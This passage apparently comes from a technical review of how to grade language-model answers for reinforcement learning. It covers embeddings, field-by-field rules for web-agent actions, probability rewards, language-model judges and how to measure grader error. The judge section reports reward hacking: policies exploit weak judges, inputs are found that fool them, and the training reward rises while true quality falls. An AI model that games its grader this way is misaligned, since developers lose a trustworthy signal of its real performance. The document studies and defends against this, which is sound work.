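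| Faithful rewrite ranked first | 0.42% | 29.37% |

On average, the rewrite is now closer to the original than the altered copy is. But the altered copy is still closer in about 70% of cases, usually by a small margin. The average favours the rewrite because its margins are larger in the other cases. A reward based on this embedding would still score the wrong text higher in most such comparisons.

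The training also made the model worse at recognising that one text follows from another, because the new model treats any omission as a difference. A classifier using its embeddings distinguished implication, contradiction and neither with 53% accuracy, down from 71%. For summaries, the correlation between the similarity score and experts' ratings of factual consistency fell from 0.21 to 0.02. A grader based on this model might therefore penalise a short correct answer for leaving out irrelevant details of a longer reference. The model could also still miss a wrong relation between names that appeared in both texts. The texts averaged 116 words before rewriting, so the results may not carry over to answers of a few words.

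### Giving the embedding model the question

In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) trained an embedding model that takes the question together with each answer as input. They needed it to estimate how certain a language model is, which is usually done by sampling several answers to the same question and measuring how much they agree. This requires a score that changes when the facts differ but not when only the wording does. An ordinary sentence-embedding model gave an average similarity of 0.91 between correct answers and copies with the key fact changed.

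For training data, the researchers sampled several answers from Llama-3.1-8B to each question in NQ-Open, a set of factual questions. A second language model labelled them correct or incorrect. Each training example combined two correct answers, x and p, with an incorrect answer n to the same question. The loss was

L = max(0, cos(x, n) − cos(x, p) + 0.2).

The loss reaches zero once x is closer to the other correct answer than to the wrong one by at least 0.2. All three answers are about the same topic, so the model can't lower the loss by recognising the topic alone. The wrong answers are also mistakes that a language model actually made, unlike the altered copies in *Focus On Facts*.

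The new embeddings improved existing methods for estimating uncertainty in 120 of 126 comparisons. The best one averaged an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest earlier method. AUROC here is the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen reliable answer as more reliable than a randomly chosen unreliable one.

Hoche and colleagues didn't test grading against a reference or training on the score, so their results aren't evidence that the model would work as a reward. Their method assumes that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing, which is true when the question asks for a capital city but not when it asks for any prime above 100. The similarity score is also still the same when the two answers are swapped, although answer equivalence can depend on which one is the reference.

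To estimate uncertainty, a cross-encoder has to process every pair of sampled answers, whereas the embedding model embeds each answer only once. This advantage matters less for grading, where each answer is compared with only one reference or a few, so using a cross-encoder is practical.

### Comparing answers field by field

A program can split an answer into parts and compare each with a suitable rule, instead of using one score for the whole answer. *RMSWeb* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that operate a web browser. Each action has a type, such as clicking or typing, and fields, such as the number of the page element or the text to enter. Text similarity is misleading here because elements 18 and 19 look alike as strings but may be different buttons, and "100" resembles "1000".

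The grader first checks the type of action, then the fields that matter most for it. It uses text similarity only to compare the contents of a field with the contents of the same field in the reference. Four of the rules are:

| Action | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | everything matches | right element, minor setting differs | wrong element |
| Type text | everything matches | right place, very similar text | wrong place or different text |
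| Open an address | everything matches | right site and page | wrong destination |
| Search | same query | similar query | different query |

An invalid action or one of the wrong type gets 0. The rules aren't perfect, because an address with the right site and page gets 0.7 even if the rest of it, which may contain a date, is different.

The training program also sets a minimum reward for comparing answers. It updates the policy on the differences within a group only if the rewards vary enough and at least one is 0.55 or higher, which requires an action with the essentials right. For many of the other groups, it trains the policy directly on the reference action. The minimum prevents training from reinforcing the best-looking of four wrong answers, which would happen with cosine similarity. It works because a reward of 0.7 has a clear meaning, unlike a cosine of 0.7.

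Reinforcement learning raised an 8-billion-parameter agent's success rate by 2.4 to 7.0 points on three tests. Removing both the minimum and the direct training on references cut it by 1.5 to 3.8 points. But Liu and colleagues used the same reward in every run, so the experiments don't show how much the field-by-field comparison contributed or which grading errors it prevented. They also note that the grader can't credit a valid action that differs from the reference.

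A grader could apply the same idea to short answers by comparing dates by day, month and year, converting quantities to a common unit, looking up names in a list of aliases, and requiring an exact match for multiple-choice options. "June 16, 1909" would fail against "June 16, 1911" because the year is wrong, and "0.5–1.4 m" would match "50–140 cm". The grader would need similarity, or preferably a trained classifier, only for descriptions and reasons. This method depends on splitting the answer correctly, so extraction errors would remain.

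### Rewarding the probability of the reference

Some methods use the reference answer without a grader. The policy writes its reasoning, then the program adds the reference answer after it and calculates the probability that the policy would have written that answer there. This probability is the reward, so reasoning that makes the reference answer more likely gets a higher reward.

Gupta and Joshi describe two such methods. VeriFree uses the probability of the whole reference as the reward, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If there is only one correct answer, this equals the average exact-match reward. Suppose that after some reasoning the policy would write the reference 30% of the time. Exact match gives a reward of 1 in 30% of samples and 0 in the rest, while VeriFree always gives 0.3, which removes the randomness from sampling the answer.

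*RLPR* (2025) uses the average probability of the tokens instead. If a reference has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the product is 0.08 and the average is 0.63, so a single unexpected word affects the average less. This helps if the word is unimportant, but if it is the wrong year in a date, the average has the same weakness as token F1.

*RLPR* measured how well each reward separates correct from incorrect responses, again by AUROC. On general questions, a rule scored 0.61 and a language model trained for grading scored 0.69. The probability reward reached about 0.90, according to Gupta and Joshi. For a grader that returns only 0 or 1, J equals 2 × AUROC − 1, so the rule had a J of 0.22 and the trained grader had a J of 0.38.

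The rule did much better in mathematics, where it scored 0.95 and the trained grader scored 0.92. A probability reward is therefore more useful on general questions. *RLPR* also reports almost no correlation between this reward and response length, so the policy gains little by padding its reasoning.

Correct answers worded differently from the reference remain a problem. If the reasoning leads the policy to write "0.5–1.4 m", the policy may give a reference answer of "50–140 cm" a low probability, although both are correct. The reward then favours reasoning that ends in the reference's wording. Adding equivalent references to VeriFree helped only slightly, and Gupta and Joshi cite a later study that found the same weakness in probability rewards generally. They also report that the same method's scores vary between papers because the papers use different graders for the final test.

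### Using a language model as judge

A language model used as a judge can recognise paraphrases that rules miss, but it can also be too lenient, and some judges approve empty or irrelevant answers. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Another study fine-tuned a judge on inputs that had fooled it. This prevented all eight of the collapses that had occurred with the original judge, but a new search found other inputs that fooled the improved one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* examined judges that score medical and scientific answers against a list of criteria. With a weak judge, the training reward rose a lot, but scores based on the verdicts of three stronger models didn't rise to match, and the gap widened during training.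 A stronger judge reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it, and even a strong judge couldn't penalise faults that the criteria didn't mention.

### What to measure during training

No remedy is known to handle every kind of error, so it is important to notice when the grader starts to fail. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the false-positive and false-negative rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training, and reporting the two rates separately. J can be reported instead if it has a margin of error.

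One way to measure the rates is to have people check a random sample of accepted answers and another of rejected ones. Let s be the share of all answers that the grader accepts, u the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and v the share of rejected answers that are correct. Then

true accuracy = s(1 − u) + (1 − s)v,

false-positive rate = su / [su + (1 − s)(1 − v)],

false-negative rate = (1 − s)v / [(1 − s)v + s(1 − u)].

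In this invented example, the reward rises while the policy gets worse:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers (s) | 60% | 95% |
| Wrong among the accepted (u) | 10% | 40% |
| Correct among the rejected (v) | 20% | 10% |
| True accuracy | 62% | 57.5% |
| False-positive rate | 16% | 89% |
| False-negative rate | 13% | 1% |
| J | 0.71 | 0.10 |

The appeals procedure checks only rejected answers, so it would miss this failure. The false-negative rate even improves, because the grader now accepts almost everything.

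A small sample can reveal a large change in the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If 10 of 100 accepted answers are wrong, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way, small enough to distinguish 10% from 40%. Detecting a slow decline in grading accuracy would take more answers or more frequent checks, and finding rare errors requires a targeted search. Gupta and Joshi also recommend testing model-based graders with inputs designed to fool them.

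They also advise tracking the true reward alongside the training reward, and reporting both the final and the best version of the policy, since reporting only the best could hide a later collapse. A report should also give the grader's version, its extraction settings, and the share of invalid responses.

The final evaluation needs a different grader from the one used in training, since a policy that has learned to exploit a grader will also score well when the same grader tests it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* used a panel of three models from different developers. But the models on a panel can make the same mistakes. In one study cited by Gupta and Joshi, the errors of nine leading models were so strongly correlated that their verdicts were worth only about two independent votes. People should therefore still check some of the answers on which the whole panel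 agrees.
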